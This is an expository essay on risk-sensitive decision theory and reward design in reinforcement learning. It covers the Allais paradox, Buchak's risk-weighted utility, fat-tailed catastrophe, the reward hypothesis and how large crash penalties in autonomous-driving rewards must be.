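Suppose circumstance $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. One option has utility 1 in every circumstance. The other has utility 2 in the first 20 and −100 in all later ones, which together have a probability of about one in a million. The second option's expected utility is 1.9999, so an expected-utility agent takes it. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the criterion values it at $0.99 \times 1.9999 + 0.01 \times (-100) \approx 0.98$, which is less than 1, so an agent following the criterion declines it. This agent would also decline if the disaster began only at circumstance 1,000, because the $0.01 \times (-100)$ term does not depend on the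 disaster's probability. But it would accept if the utility before the disaster were 3 instead of 2. This matches Chichilnisky's verdict on Arrow's case, that no chance of death is small enough to accept for a fraction of a cent, while some chance may be small enough to accept for a billion dollars or a cancer cure.

The criterion is hard to apply, however. If a problem has only finitely many circumstances, each with a positive probability, there is no remote tail and the criterion ranks options as expected utility does. One step of the two-state example has two possible results, so the criterion gives no extra weight to a 1% risk of catastrophe, or even to a one-in-a-billion risk. Over an endless run, there are infinitely many possible results, because the catastrophe can come on any step. But the rare runs are the lucky ones, in which the catastrophe comes very late and the return approaches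 10. The extra term is therefore 10, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ it raises the score of always taking the risk from 0.917 to about 1.01.

$\Phi$ is hard to compute even where the tail does contain disasters. Many options have utilities that do not converge to a limit. Chichilnisky explains that extending $\Phi$ to them requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that a suitable object exists without giving a formula for it. She also leaves open how to define risk aversion for such rankings, and notes that optimising them needs new mathematical tools.

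Her practical example is an electricity company that maximises the expected amount of power it delivers while minimising the probability of a blackout. If the company combines these aims in a weighted sum, it is maximising an ordinary expectation, because the weight acts as a fine for each blackout and the probability times the weight is the expected fine. The company can then express its fear of blackouts without giving up any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

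### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case against independence. It consists of two separate choices, and in both the prize depends on one ticket drawn from a hundred. The table gives the prizes.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| $L_2$ | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
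| $L_3$ | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| $L_4$ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer $L_1$ to $L_2$ and $L_4$ to $L_3$. No utility function allows both. With utilities for prizes in millions, the preference for $L_4$ over $L_3$ requires

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the preference for $L_1$ over $L_2$ requires the same inequality in the opposite direction. The two choices differ only in the last column, where the prize does not depend on what the person chooses. In a version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with prizes of about $2,400, at least 65% of subjects made the corresponding pair of choices, by Chichilnisky's account.

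A defender of expected utility can remove the contradiction by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who ends up with nothing after refusing a certain million also suffers regret, so "nothing" in $L_3$ is worse than "nothing" in $L_1$. But with sufficiently fine descriptions, any pattern of choice can be made to satisfy the axioms.

Others think the preferences are reasonable as they stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to describe both with a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first, although only the drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup values it less.

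Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem (2000) shows that a flattening utility function can be a poor explanation of caution about small stakes. Suppose such a function explains why someone, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The utility of an extra dollar must then fall by at least an eleventh with every further $210 of wealth. These falls compound so fast that the person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Few people who turn down the small bet are that cautious, so something other than the utility of money seems to explain their refusal.

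### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst possible outcome. Her theory adds a risk function $r$ to the utilities and probabilities. With the outcomes in order from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\bigl(P(\text{at least as good as } x_i)\bigr)\,\bigl(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\bigr).$$

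The agent counts the worst utility in full, since it is sure of getting at least that much. It weights each improvement by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of obtaining that improvement. If $r(p) = p$, the formula is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent has a convex $r$, such as $r(p) = p^2$, so it discounts improvements more the less likely they are.

With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, this risk function matches the choices most people make in the Allais problem. $L_1$ scores $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, more than the $0.11^2 = 0.0121$ for $L_2$. $L_3$ scores $0.99^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.9901$, just below the 1 for $L_4$. An expected-utility agent with the same utilities would prefer $L_3$ to $L_4$, because their expected utilities are 1.09 and 1.

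The function $p^2$ also changes the decision in the driving task of Löhr and colleagues, if its rewards are treated as utilities. The direct route gave about 32 with probability 0.73 and about −11 otherwise, so its risk-weighted value is roughly $-11 + 0.73^2 \times 43 \approx 12$. The detour is worth 14, so this agent takes the detour.

Buchak's theory adds less caution when the crash is much rarer. A worst outcome with probability $q$ receives the weight $1 - r(1-q)$, which is about $2q$ when $r(p) = p^2$ and $q$ is small. The agent therefore treats a one-in-10-million crash like a two-in-10-million crash. A designer could get the same effect in an expected-utility agent by doubling the harm assigned to the crash. If $r$ is steeper near 1, the factor is larger, but the weight still shrinks in proportion to the probability unless the slope there is infinite. The theory differs most from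 expected utility when bad outcomes are fairly common.

### The reply from dynamic consistency

Agents that violate independence may fail to carry out their own plans. Suppose that, in the choice between $L_3$ and $L_4$, the organisers first reveal whether the ticket number is from 12 to 100. If it is, the agent receives $1 million. If not, the agent can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the announcement, the agent with $r(p) = p^2$ plans to take the certain $1 million, because it ranks $L_4$ above $L_3$.

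Now the organisers announce that the ticket is among the first eleven. The certain million is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth $2 \times (10/11)^2 \approx 1.65$, so the agent gambles. It therefore ends up with $L_3$, which it considered worse than $L_4$. Beforehand, it would have paid a little to prevent this choice, or to hear the announcement only after committing itself. A car with such preferences could plan to take the safe road, then abandon the plan at the junction, having learnt only that it had got that far.

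For an expected-utility agent this cannot happen, because what would have happened on the other branch adds the same amount to every plan. Bellman's equation relies on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Peter Hammond (1988) that anyone who does not maximise expected utility must, over time, either be inconsistent or let choices depend on something besides their consequences.

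The second possibility may not be so bad, because an agent can stick to the plan that looked best at the start, even though it would now choose differently if it were starting afresh. People find this hard, but a designer can fix a car's whole policy before it leaves. The policy is harder to compute, since the problem no longer splits into one-step problems. Whether sticking to the plan is rational remains in dispute, since a branch that can no longer occur makes the car give up the option it now ranks higher at the junction.

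### When losses have no limit

The proof of the theorem used a worst outcome to anchor the utility scale. If losses can grow without limit, there is no worst outcome, and the expectation may not exist. In a reversed St Petersburg game, for example, the player loses $2^n$ units of utility with probability $2^{-n}$ for each positive integer $n$, so the expected loss is infinite even though every possible loss is finite. Any option with a chance of leading to this game, however small, then has an expected utility of minus infinity. Maximising the expectation cannot rank such options against each other, which is the same problem that an infinite crash penalty causes.

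Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate policy faces a problem of this kind. He asked how much consumption society should give up today to secure one extra unit for people about two centuries from now. Let $Y$ be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, $\eta$ the degree of risk aversion and $\beta$ the discount for time. The answer is

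$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right],$$

because an extra unit is worth most in futures where people have almost nothing and $Y$ is very negative. If $Y$ follows a normal distribution with a known spread, this quantity is finite. But nobody knows the spread, and once the calculation allows for that, the probability of very negative values falls only as a power of $Y$. The factor $e^{-\eta Y}$ grows exponentially, which is faster than any power, so the expectation is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough. Weitzman's name for this result is the dismal theorem.

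He put the probability of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%, and stressed that these were crude guesses. To get a finite answer, he capped the possible loss with a parameter modelled on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in the risk of death. His parameter applies to civilisation instead of one person. The policy advice then depends heavily on the size of the cap, which the theory doesn't determine.

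Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs strong assumptions. In his simplified version, the probability density of a very low consumption level $c$ is proportional to $c^k$, and utility falls towards minus infinity like $-c^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures risk aversion. Expected utility is finite if $k + 2 > \alpha$. For example, it is finite when $k = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2.5$, but not when $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 3.5$. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to make expected utility minus infinity, and in his data on past collapses of consumption the tail did not appear to be fat enough.

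Nordhaus also objected to assigning zero consumption a utility of minus infinity. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it cost $10 trillion, a society with this utility function would pay even if the probability were $10^{-20}$. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. He added that the theorem does not include policies, and that an infinite expected loss cannot guide decisions if no action would change the worst cases. Dethier thinks Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities a decision-maker should consider at all.

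Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, shows how someone could exploit the same weakness. A stranger without a weapon demands a wallet and threatens to cause some enormous harm by magic if the victim refuses. Suppose the wallet is worth 100 units of utility and the victim gives the threat a probability of one in $10^{15}$. A threatened harm of $10^{18}$ units then carries an expected loss of 1,000 units, so an expected-utility maximiser hands over the wallet. If the victim is more sceptical, the stranger can name a larger harm. The victim is safe only if the probability they assign to a threat falls at least as fast as its size grows, and the axioms don't guarantee that.

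One response, which goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. An agent that does this can refuse Pascal's mugger, but its decisions then depend on how it divides up its risks. With a threshold of one in a million, a driver in the 1970s would ignore the chance of a fatal accident on every trip, even though the chance over fifty years of driving was about 1%.

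Another response is to hold that utility is bounded, as the philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999. Every expectation is then finite, and beyond some point the mugger can't raise the stakes. Returns in a standard MDP are already bounded if its rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. In the two-state example, no return can be lower than −100.

The drawback of bounding utility is that it must flatten out as harm grows. Suppose the utility of $n$ deaths is $-1000\,(1 - 0.9^n)$, so that the first death lowers utility by 100 and no number of deaths lowers it by more than 1,000. Going from 50 deaths to 100 then lowers it by only about 5. An agent with this utility function prefers an even chance of 100 deaths or none to ten deaths for certain, since the gamble has an expected utility of about −500 and ten deaths have a utility of about −651. For a car, a designer can set the bound so far out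 that the curve is almost straight over every accident the car could cause. This is harder in Weitzman's problem, because the possible losses include the end of civilisation.

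## The assumption that utility is a sum of rewards

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows an agent to value a whole outcome in any way it likes. In a Markov decision process the outcome is a complete run, so the utility could be any function of the run's states and actions. Expected return is much more specific. It assumes that

$$u(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

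Each step adds to utility an amount that depends only on that step and on how late it comes. A reward that ignores what the agent has collected before is called a Markov reward. Unless the state records the delay so far, saving a minute is then worth as much for an ambulance that is already too late as for one that can still arrive in time. A designer can accept all four classical axioms and still reject this assumption.

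### The fifth axiom

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which assumptions the hypothesis requires. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions.

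If these preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and this is already enough to define a reward. The reward for a step $t$ after history $h$ is the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. But each reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, so the agent may need to remember all of it to compute the reward. For example, an agent that makes the same turn at the same junction twice can earn a different reward each time.

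A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible futures, and let $t \cdot A$ be the future $A$ with the step $t$ in front of it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

A first step may weaken all the agent's preferences about what follows by the same factor, but it can't reverse any of them. For example, a near miss can't make a driver more cautious unless it has changed the situation ahead.

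Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. For example, if $\gamma(t) = 1$ and the step is a traffic jam, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of a good trip after the jam or a bad trip without it, and an even chance of a bad trip after the jam or a good trip without it. The chance of a jam is one half in both lotteries, and the agent must not care which trip the jam delays.

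The sum of rewards follows quickly. Give the empty history a utility of 0 and use it as $B$. With $r(t)$ for the utility of the step $t$ alone, the axiom becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

and applying this to one step after another yields a discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such an $r$ and $\gamma$ exist. The usual expected return is the case in which $\gamma$ is the same for every step. The rewards are unique except for their unit, so a designer is not free to add a constant to each of them. An extra point per step makes long runs more attractive, and a point less per step makes a crash that ends the run early look better than it should.

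Bowling and colleagues compare policies by assuming that one is at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every sufficiently long horizon. In the two-state example without discounting, playing safe is better at every horizon beyond 20 steps, so it counts as the better policy. Abel, who worked on the theorem, now treats this assumption as one natural choice among others. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suspect that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible ways to connect rewards with preferences.

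### A choice that depends on past rewards

Many risk-averse agents violate the fifth axiom. One example is the investor from Li and Czarnecki, who cannot afford to lose more than 15. Suppose this investor faces two rounds. In the first, the investor has no choice and gains or loses 10 with equal probability. In the second, the investor chooses between a cautious investment, which gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10, and a bold one, which gains 20 with probability 0.75 and otherwise loses 20. The investor's utility is the total gain or loss over both rounds, minus a penalty if the total loss exceeds 15. The penalty is the square of the excess. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

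| First round | Cautious investment | Bold investment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Loss of 10 | −4.5 | −56.25 |

The investor should be bold after a gain, when they can absorb a loss of 20, and cautious after a loss, when another loss of 20 would be ruinous. This plan has an expected utility of 7.75. If the second round is a single state, a policy that depends only on the state must choose the same action in both cases. The best such policy is to be cautious every time, which has an expected utility of 6.75.

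No Markov reward on these states can express the investor's aim. The gain and the loss are both first steps, and the fifth axiom does not allow a preference that holds after the gain to reverse after the loss. Li and Czarnecki's correction applies only to single losses above 15, so it misses the run with two losses of 10, which total 20.

Bowling and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its objective is the mean total minus a large enough penalty for variance, it should choose whichever number it did not receive first, so that the total is always 1. A risk-neutral agent in an ordinary MDP never needs to base its choice on past rewards in this way.

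The exponential utility function is an exception when there is no discounting. Let $R(h)$ be the plain sum of rewards in a history and let $u(h) = 1 - e^{-\theta R(h)}$, where $\theta$ measures risk aversion. Then

$$u(t \cdot h) = \bigl(1 - e^{-\theta r(t)}\bigr) + e^{-\theta r(t)}\,u(h),$$

which has the form of the theorem, with a new reward and a factor that depends on the step. A loss of 10 with $\theta = 0.1$ has a factor of about 2.7, so everything after it counts for more. The fifth axiom allows factors only up to 1, but Bowling and colleagues show that larger ones correspond to a slightly weaker condition, under which a first step still never reverses a preference.

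With discounting, even exponential utility makes the best action depend on more than the state. Thoppe and colleagues warn that maximising the exponential utility of a discounted return can lead to policies that change over time. In their two-state example, an agent with utility $-e^{-0.1G}$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ plays safe for the first 37 steps, then takes the risk at every step and ends up in the bad state with probability 1. The agent switches because, by step 38, discounting has reduced the loss from about 100 to about 2, and the utility function is almost a straight line over such a small range.

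### Rankings that no Markov reward reproduces

A designer might hope to find some cleverly chosen reward that makes an expected-return agent risk-averse about the original return. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose two Markov rewards with the same $\gamma$, at least 0.5, put all conceivable runs in the same order. Then their returns satisfy

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0,$$

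so they differ only in their zero point and their unit. The square root, the logarithm and the exponential all bend the scale, and no Markov reward has a return that equals any of them applied to $G_1$.

The proof relies on returns covering a range of values without gaps. If each step in a run gives a reward of either 1 or 0, the run's return is a sum of some of the powers $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.5$, these sums work like binary digits and reach every number from 0 to 2. A larger $\gamma$ leaves no gaps either. Enough different runs therefore have equal returns to fix the relative size of all the rewards, and a second reward function that agrees on every such tie must be a rescaled copy of the first. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the result also holds for $\gamma$ below 0.5, but designers rarely discount that steeply.

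The result also holds for lotteries over runs. An agent that maximises the expectation of $f(G)$ has $f(G)$ as its utility, and two utilities that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in zero point and unit. A Markov reward that ranked all lotteries over runs as this agent does would therefore need a return of the form $b\,f(G) + a$, which is impossible unless $f$ is a straight line.

Skalse and Abate also consider agents with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. They show that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on the expected returns only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Suppose a car may take any of three roads, with deliberately large risks:

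| Road | Probability of a crash | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Hill road | 0% | 40 minutes |
| Ring road | 1% | 30 minutes |
| Motorway | 2% | 20 minutes |

A designer who sets a safety threshold of 1% and wants the fastest road within it ranks the ring road first, the hill road second and the motorway last. No weighted sum gives this order, because the motorway comes first if saving 10 minutes is worth an extra 1% risk, and otherwise the hill road does. A weighted sum also can't give safety absolute priority, since a large enough saving of time outweighs any finite weight on safety.

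The exceptions are cases in which the rule doesn't affect the choice of policy, such as a threshold that every policy or no policy meets, or a safety-first rule when the safest policy is always also the fastest.

Unlike the two-round investor, the threshold rule violates independence, one of the classical axioms. The rule prefers the hill road to the motorway, but this preference reverses when each option becomes an even chance of that road or the hill road. The motorway's mixture has a crash probability of 1% and an average time of 30 minutes, so it meets the threshold and beats the hill road's 40 minutes. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for constrained MDPs, which maximise one expected return subject to limits on others, and show that such problems can also violate continuity.

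### Rewarding a single policy

These impossibility results concern the ranking of all runs or all policies. If a designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the state, finding a reward is trivial. Skalse and Abate assign a reward of 0 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. In the two-state example, a reward of 0 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one makes the agent choose the safe action. A similar reward would make the car take the ring road.

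The recipe requires the designer to know the right policy beforehand, which leaves the agent little to work out. It also gives poor guidance to an agent that falls short of the optimum, as most learning agents do. Suppose one car drives slightly too slowly at every step and another drives perfectly except that it once runs into a pedestrian. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the slow car's return is −10, while the other car's is no lower than −1. A learning algorithm that had found only these two policies would keep the one that hits the pedestrian. For this reason, Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones.

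The recipe also fails for some sets of acceptable policies. Suppose a car on an empty island may keep left everywhere or keep right everywhere, but must not switch sides. A Markov reward that makes both policies optimal makes left and right equally good on every stretch of road, so a car that switches halfway is optimal too. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks and environments, no Markov reward works. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does. On the island, the designer could solve the problem by including in the state which side the car last drove on.

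### Adding the past to the state

The same remedy works for the investor. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed in 2014 that an agent can optimise a utility of its total cost by solving an ordinary MDP with a larger state space. The new state is a pair $(s,z)$, where $z$ is what the agent has collected so far. After each step $z$ becomes $z + r(s,a)$. The agent can then receive nothing along the way and $u(z)$ at the end, or receive the change in utility at each step:

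$$r'(s,z,a) = u\bigl(z + r(s,a)\bigr) - u(z).$$

This is the history-based reward of Bowling and colleagues, except that one number now stands in for the entire history.

In the investor's problem, the second round becomes two states, one with $z = 10$ and one with $z = -10$. In the first, the bold investment has an expected final utility of 20 and the cautious one 18. In the second, the bold investment has −56.25 and the cautious one −4.5. An ordinary risk-neutral agent working backwards therefore picks the bold investment in the first state and the cautious one in the second, and its expected return at the start is 7.75. The agent is averse to risk in money even though it is risk-neutral towards the new reward.

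Skalse and Abate allow for this kind of case. Their theorem covers all conceivable runs, but they point out that a reward can transform the return in any way in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state. In such an environment, the state identifies the past. Chen's risk-neutral agent, which became cautious near ruin, had the same advantage because its state was its remaining stock, which reflected all its earlier gains and losses.

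Skalse and Abate object that a reward built for one tree requires detailed knowledge of the environment and may fail in another. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the running total, because the designer needs to know only how rewards add up and the agent can learn the rest in the usual way. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also includes a proof that the agent gains nothing from using more of its history once the state contains the total, since for any policy that uses the full history, some policy based on $(s,z)$ produces the same distribution of states and totals.

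The main drawback of tracking the running total is the number of states it adds. In the two-state example without discounting, an agent that has stayed in the ordinary state for 20 steps can have any of 21 totals, from 0 to 20. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the order of the rewards matters, so there are $2^{20}$ possible totals, or about a million. The agent must also keep track of how far discounting has progressed. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) handles this by dividing the running total by $\gamma$ after every step, which keeps it in proportion to the rewards still to come. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing methods for endless problems typically treat the total as continuous, then either round it to a grid or approximate the value function.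 Rounding can move a total near a ruin threshold to the wrong side of it.

Learning also becomes harder if the whole reward arrives at the end of the run, because the agent gets little indication of which steps earned it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent that acts on its running total must also keep measuring rewards after training. This may not be possible. For example, a simulator can measure how hard a car forced the traffic behind it to brake, but the car may be unable to measure this on a real road. It would then have to rely on a learned estimate, which may contain errors.

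Sometimes a much smaller memory is enough. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the relevant events and sets the reward based on them. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a marketplace receives 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The machine only has to store which metal the agent carries. An ambulance could similarly use one extra bit to record whether its patient's deadline has passed.

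### What better reward design can repair

For a single fatal crash that ends the run, a sum of rewards is less restrictive than these results suggest. The crash is a state, and a designer can give it any finite penalty. As long as the harm doesn't depend on what the car did earlier, the only difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. Additivity causes more trouble when harm builds up over a run, as with debts, repeated injuries or a series of individually tolerable delays. The designer then has to expand the state to record the relevant history as well as change the reward, which works if the system can handle the extra memory.

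A safety threshold or an absolute priority for safety cannot be expressed as the maximisation of one expected return, however much memory the agent has, because each conflicts with independence or continuity even when the agent makes only a single choice. A designer can choose a penalty under which the best policy meets the threshold in one environment, but with other roads or other traffic the same penalty may allow more crashes than the threshold does. A designer who wants the threshold to hold in every environment therefore has to impose it as a constraint.

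Skalse and Abate also find that instructions about what could happen, rather than what does happen, are hard to express as rewards. One example is "never enter a state from which an unsafe state can be reached quickly". A Markov reward can express this instruction in any one known environment, but except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses it in every environment. For instance, a designer could penalise every following distance that is too short to stop in on a dry road, but on ice the same penalty would leave many dangerous distances unpunished.

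## How large a crash penalty must be

The obvious way to make an agent take less risk is to raise the penalty for catastrophe. In the two-state example, raising the penalty for the bad state from 10 to 12 per step is enough. The penalty is harder to choose on a real road, where every drive carries some risk. If it is too small, the agent still maximises expected return by driving recklessly, but if it is too large, the agent does so by staying parked, even in the best car anyone can build.

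### Three trips and an indifference point

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised a test for the size of a crash penalty and applied it to published research. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They had enough information to test nine. The tenth used a simulated task in which collisions appear to be impossible.

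The test compares the returns of three trips, without discounting. In one, the drive goes well until the car crashes halfway. In another, the car stays parked. In the last, it arrives. Almost anyone would rank arriving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing. The continuity axiom then implies that at some probability $p$ of arriving, setting out is exactly as good as staying parked:

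$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

A car that arrives less often than this should not drive. People make a similar judgement when they leave the car at home in a snowstorm. To make $p$ easier to interpret, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash and also drives half a trip before crashing. On a route of length $L$, the distance per collision is therefore

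$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac12\right) L.$$

Suppose a route is 10 km long, each kilometre earns 1, a crash subtracts 100 and staying parked earns 0. Arriving returns 10, and crashing halfway returns $5 - 100 = -95$. Driving and staying parked have equal expected return when the probability of arriving is $p = 95/105 \approx 0.905$, which means 9.5 completed trips and 100 km of driving per crash. Under this reward, driving beats staying parked for any car that crashes less often than once every 100 km. If a crash subtracted only 4, crashing halfway would return 1, and even a car certain to crash halfway would have a higher expected return from setting out than from staying parked.

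### What the published rewards implied

Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows two of these seven and the two functions that rank the crash last.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Distance per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | none |
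| Road junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper's appendix prints −515.71, but the reward function gives about −2,342, and only this value leads to the printed distance of 1.02 km.)

In the roundabout task, the penalty for a collision is 10, and a car at the best speed gains about 5 every tenth of a second, so it makes up for the penalty in a fifth of a second. In the CARLA task, each metre of progress adds 1 to the reward, and total collision damage subtracts 0.00002. Neither reward function gives a car that can arrive safely a reason to crash, because arriving returns about twice as much as crashing. The small penalties matter when the alternative to a dangerous drive is to wait or not to drive at all.

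Even the strictest function, from the crowd task, makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes about once per kilometre. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they calculated by multiplying the overall rate for American drivers of that age by 37. American law allows people of that age to drive but forbids drunk driving, so the crash rate at which society would be indifferent between driving and not driving probably lies somewhere between those two rates.

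These reward functions come from research published between 2017 and 2020, not from deployed cars. One of the seven is for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards. The distances also depend on assumptions, such as a 1 km route where a publication gives no length, and a 40-metre drive through pedestrians is hard to compare with a year of ordinary driving. But no plausible correction for these limitations would remove a factor of 2,000.

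### Driving rewards since 2024

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving rewards subtract a fixed number for any collision, so a gentle bump brings the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Designers set the number by hand, and it is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other reward. Some newer functions vary the penalty with the car's speed or who or what it hits. Others also penalise danger before any collision, for example when the time to collision (how soon two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed) falls below a threshold. The review recommends combining both approaches and calls for a framework for validating rewards. It found no safety standard that defines safety in a way reward designers could use.

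The review also describes a car whose way is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver waits, but an agent penalised for every second of delay may drive into the obstacle, because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the penalty for a crash. If the penalty is 1 per second of waiting and 1,000 for a crash, crashing gives a higher return than any wait of more than 17 minutes. Without discounting, no finite crash penalty is large enough if the obstacle might stay there forever.

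In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) designed a reward to avoid such behaviour. It has no penalty for running out of time, which removes a reason to crash rather than wait. The collision penalty grows with speed, and a separate term penalises the car for coming too close to others, given how fast they are moving. Each objective is scored from 0 to 1, and higher-priority objectives get larger weights. In simulated junctions without traffic lights, cars trained on this reward collided 21% less often on average than cars trained on the baseline rewards, and got further along their routes.

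Abouelazm and colleagues argue that a larger collision penalty alone cannot fully solve the problem, because it ignores the risky actions that lead up to a collision. This is not quite right for an agent that knows the true crash probabilities, since its expected return already counts the crashes that tailgating makes more likely. But a learning agent does not know these probabilities, and a separate penalty for tailgating discourages the behaviour long before the agent has had enough crashes to estimate them. The separate penalty therefore does more to make up for poor probability estimates than to correct a crash penalty of the wrong size.

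Rewarding a car for keeping away from other vehicles has its own dangers. Knox and colleagues classify this as reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good results instead of the results themselves. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

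The 2025 reward still does not tie the penalty to an acceptable crash rate. Abouelazm and colleagues tuned the overall collision weight by experiment, and their 21% reduction in collisions is relative to other rewards, so it does not show how far the car drives between crashes.

### From an acceptable crash rate to a penalty

A designer can run the test of Knox and colleagues backwards, by first deciding how rarely a car must crash for driving to be acceptable. Suppose each kilometre earns $w$, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs $K$. A car that crashes once every $D$ kilometres earns $wD$ between crashes and loses $K$ at each one. It does exactly as well as a parked car if

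$$K = wD.$$

The invented example above fits this formula, with a reward of 1 per kilometre, a penalty of 100 and a distance of 100 km. The drunk teenager would need a penalty of roughly 2,000. A sober driver of the same age has 37 times fewer crashes, which puts the distance in the tens of thousands of kilometres or somewhat higher. If the designer requires 100,000 km per collision, the penalty has the following size relative to ordinary rewards:

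| Ordinary reward | Amount | Crash penalty as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| A trip of 10 km | 10 | 10,000 |
| One kilometre | 1 | 100,000 |
| A tenth of a second at 60 km/h | 1/600 | 60 million |

In the roundabout task, the penalty was only about twice the reward for a tenth of a second.

A penalty of 100,000 makes a car stay parked if it would crash more than once every 100,000 km. It also determines how much crash risk the agent accepts in each manoeuvre. If overtaking a lorry is worth as much to the agent as an extra 100 metres of progress, or 0.1, it overtakes when this adds less than one in a million to the probability of a crash. How often the car crashes overall depends on how many such opportunities the roads offer, so the penalty does not guarantee that it will crash only once every 100,000 km.

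### From the value of a statistical life to a penalty

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation measures the benefit of preventing a death by the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000, that value is $11.6 million, which was the department's figure for 2020, according to Knox and colleagues. Weitzman's cap on losses is modelled on the value of a statistical life.

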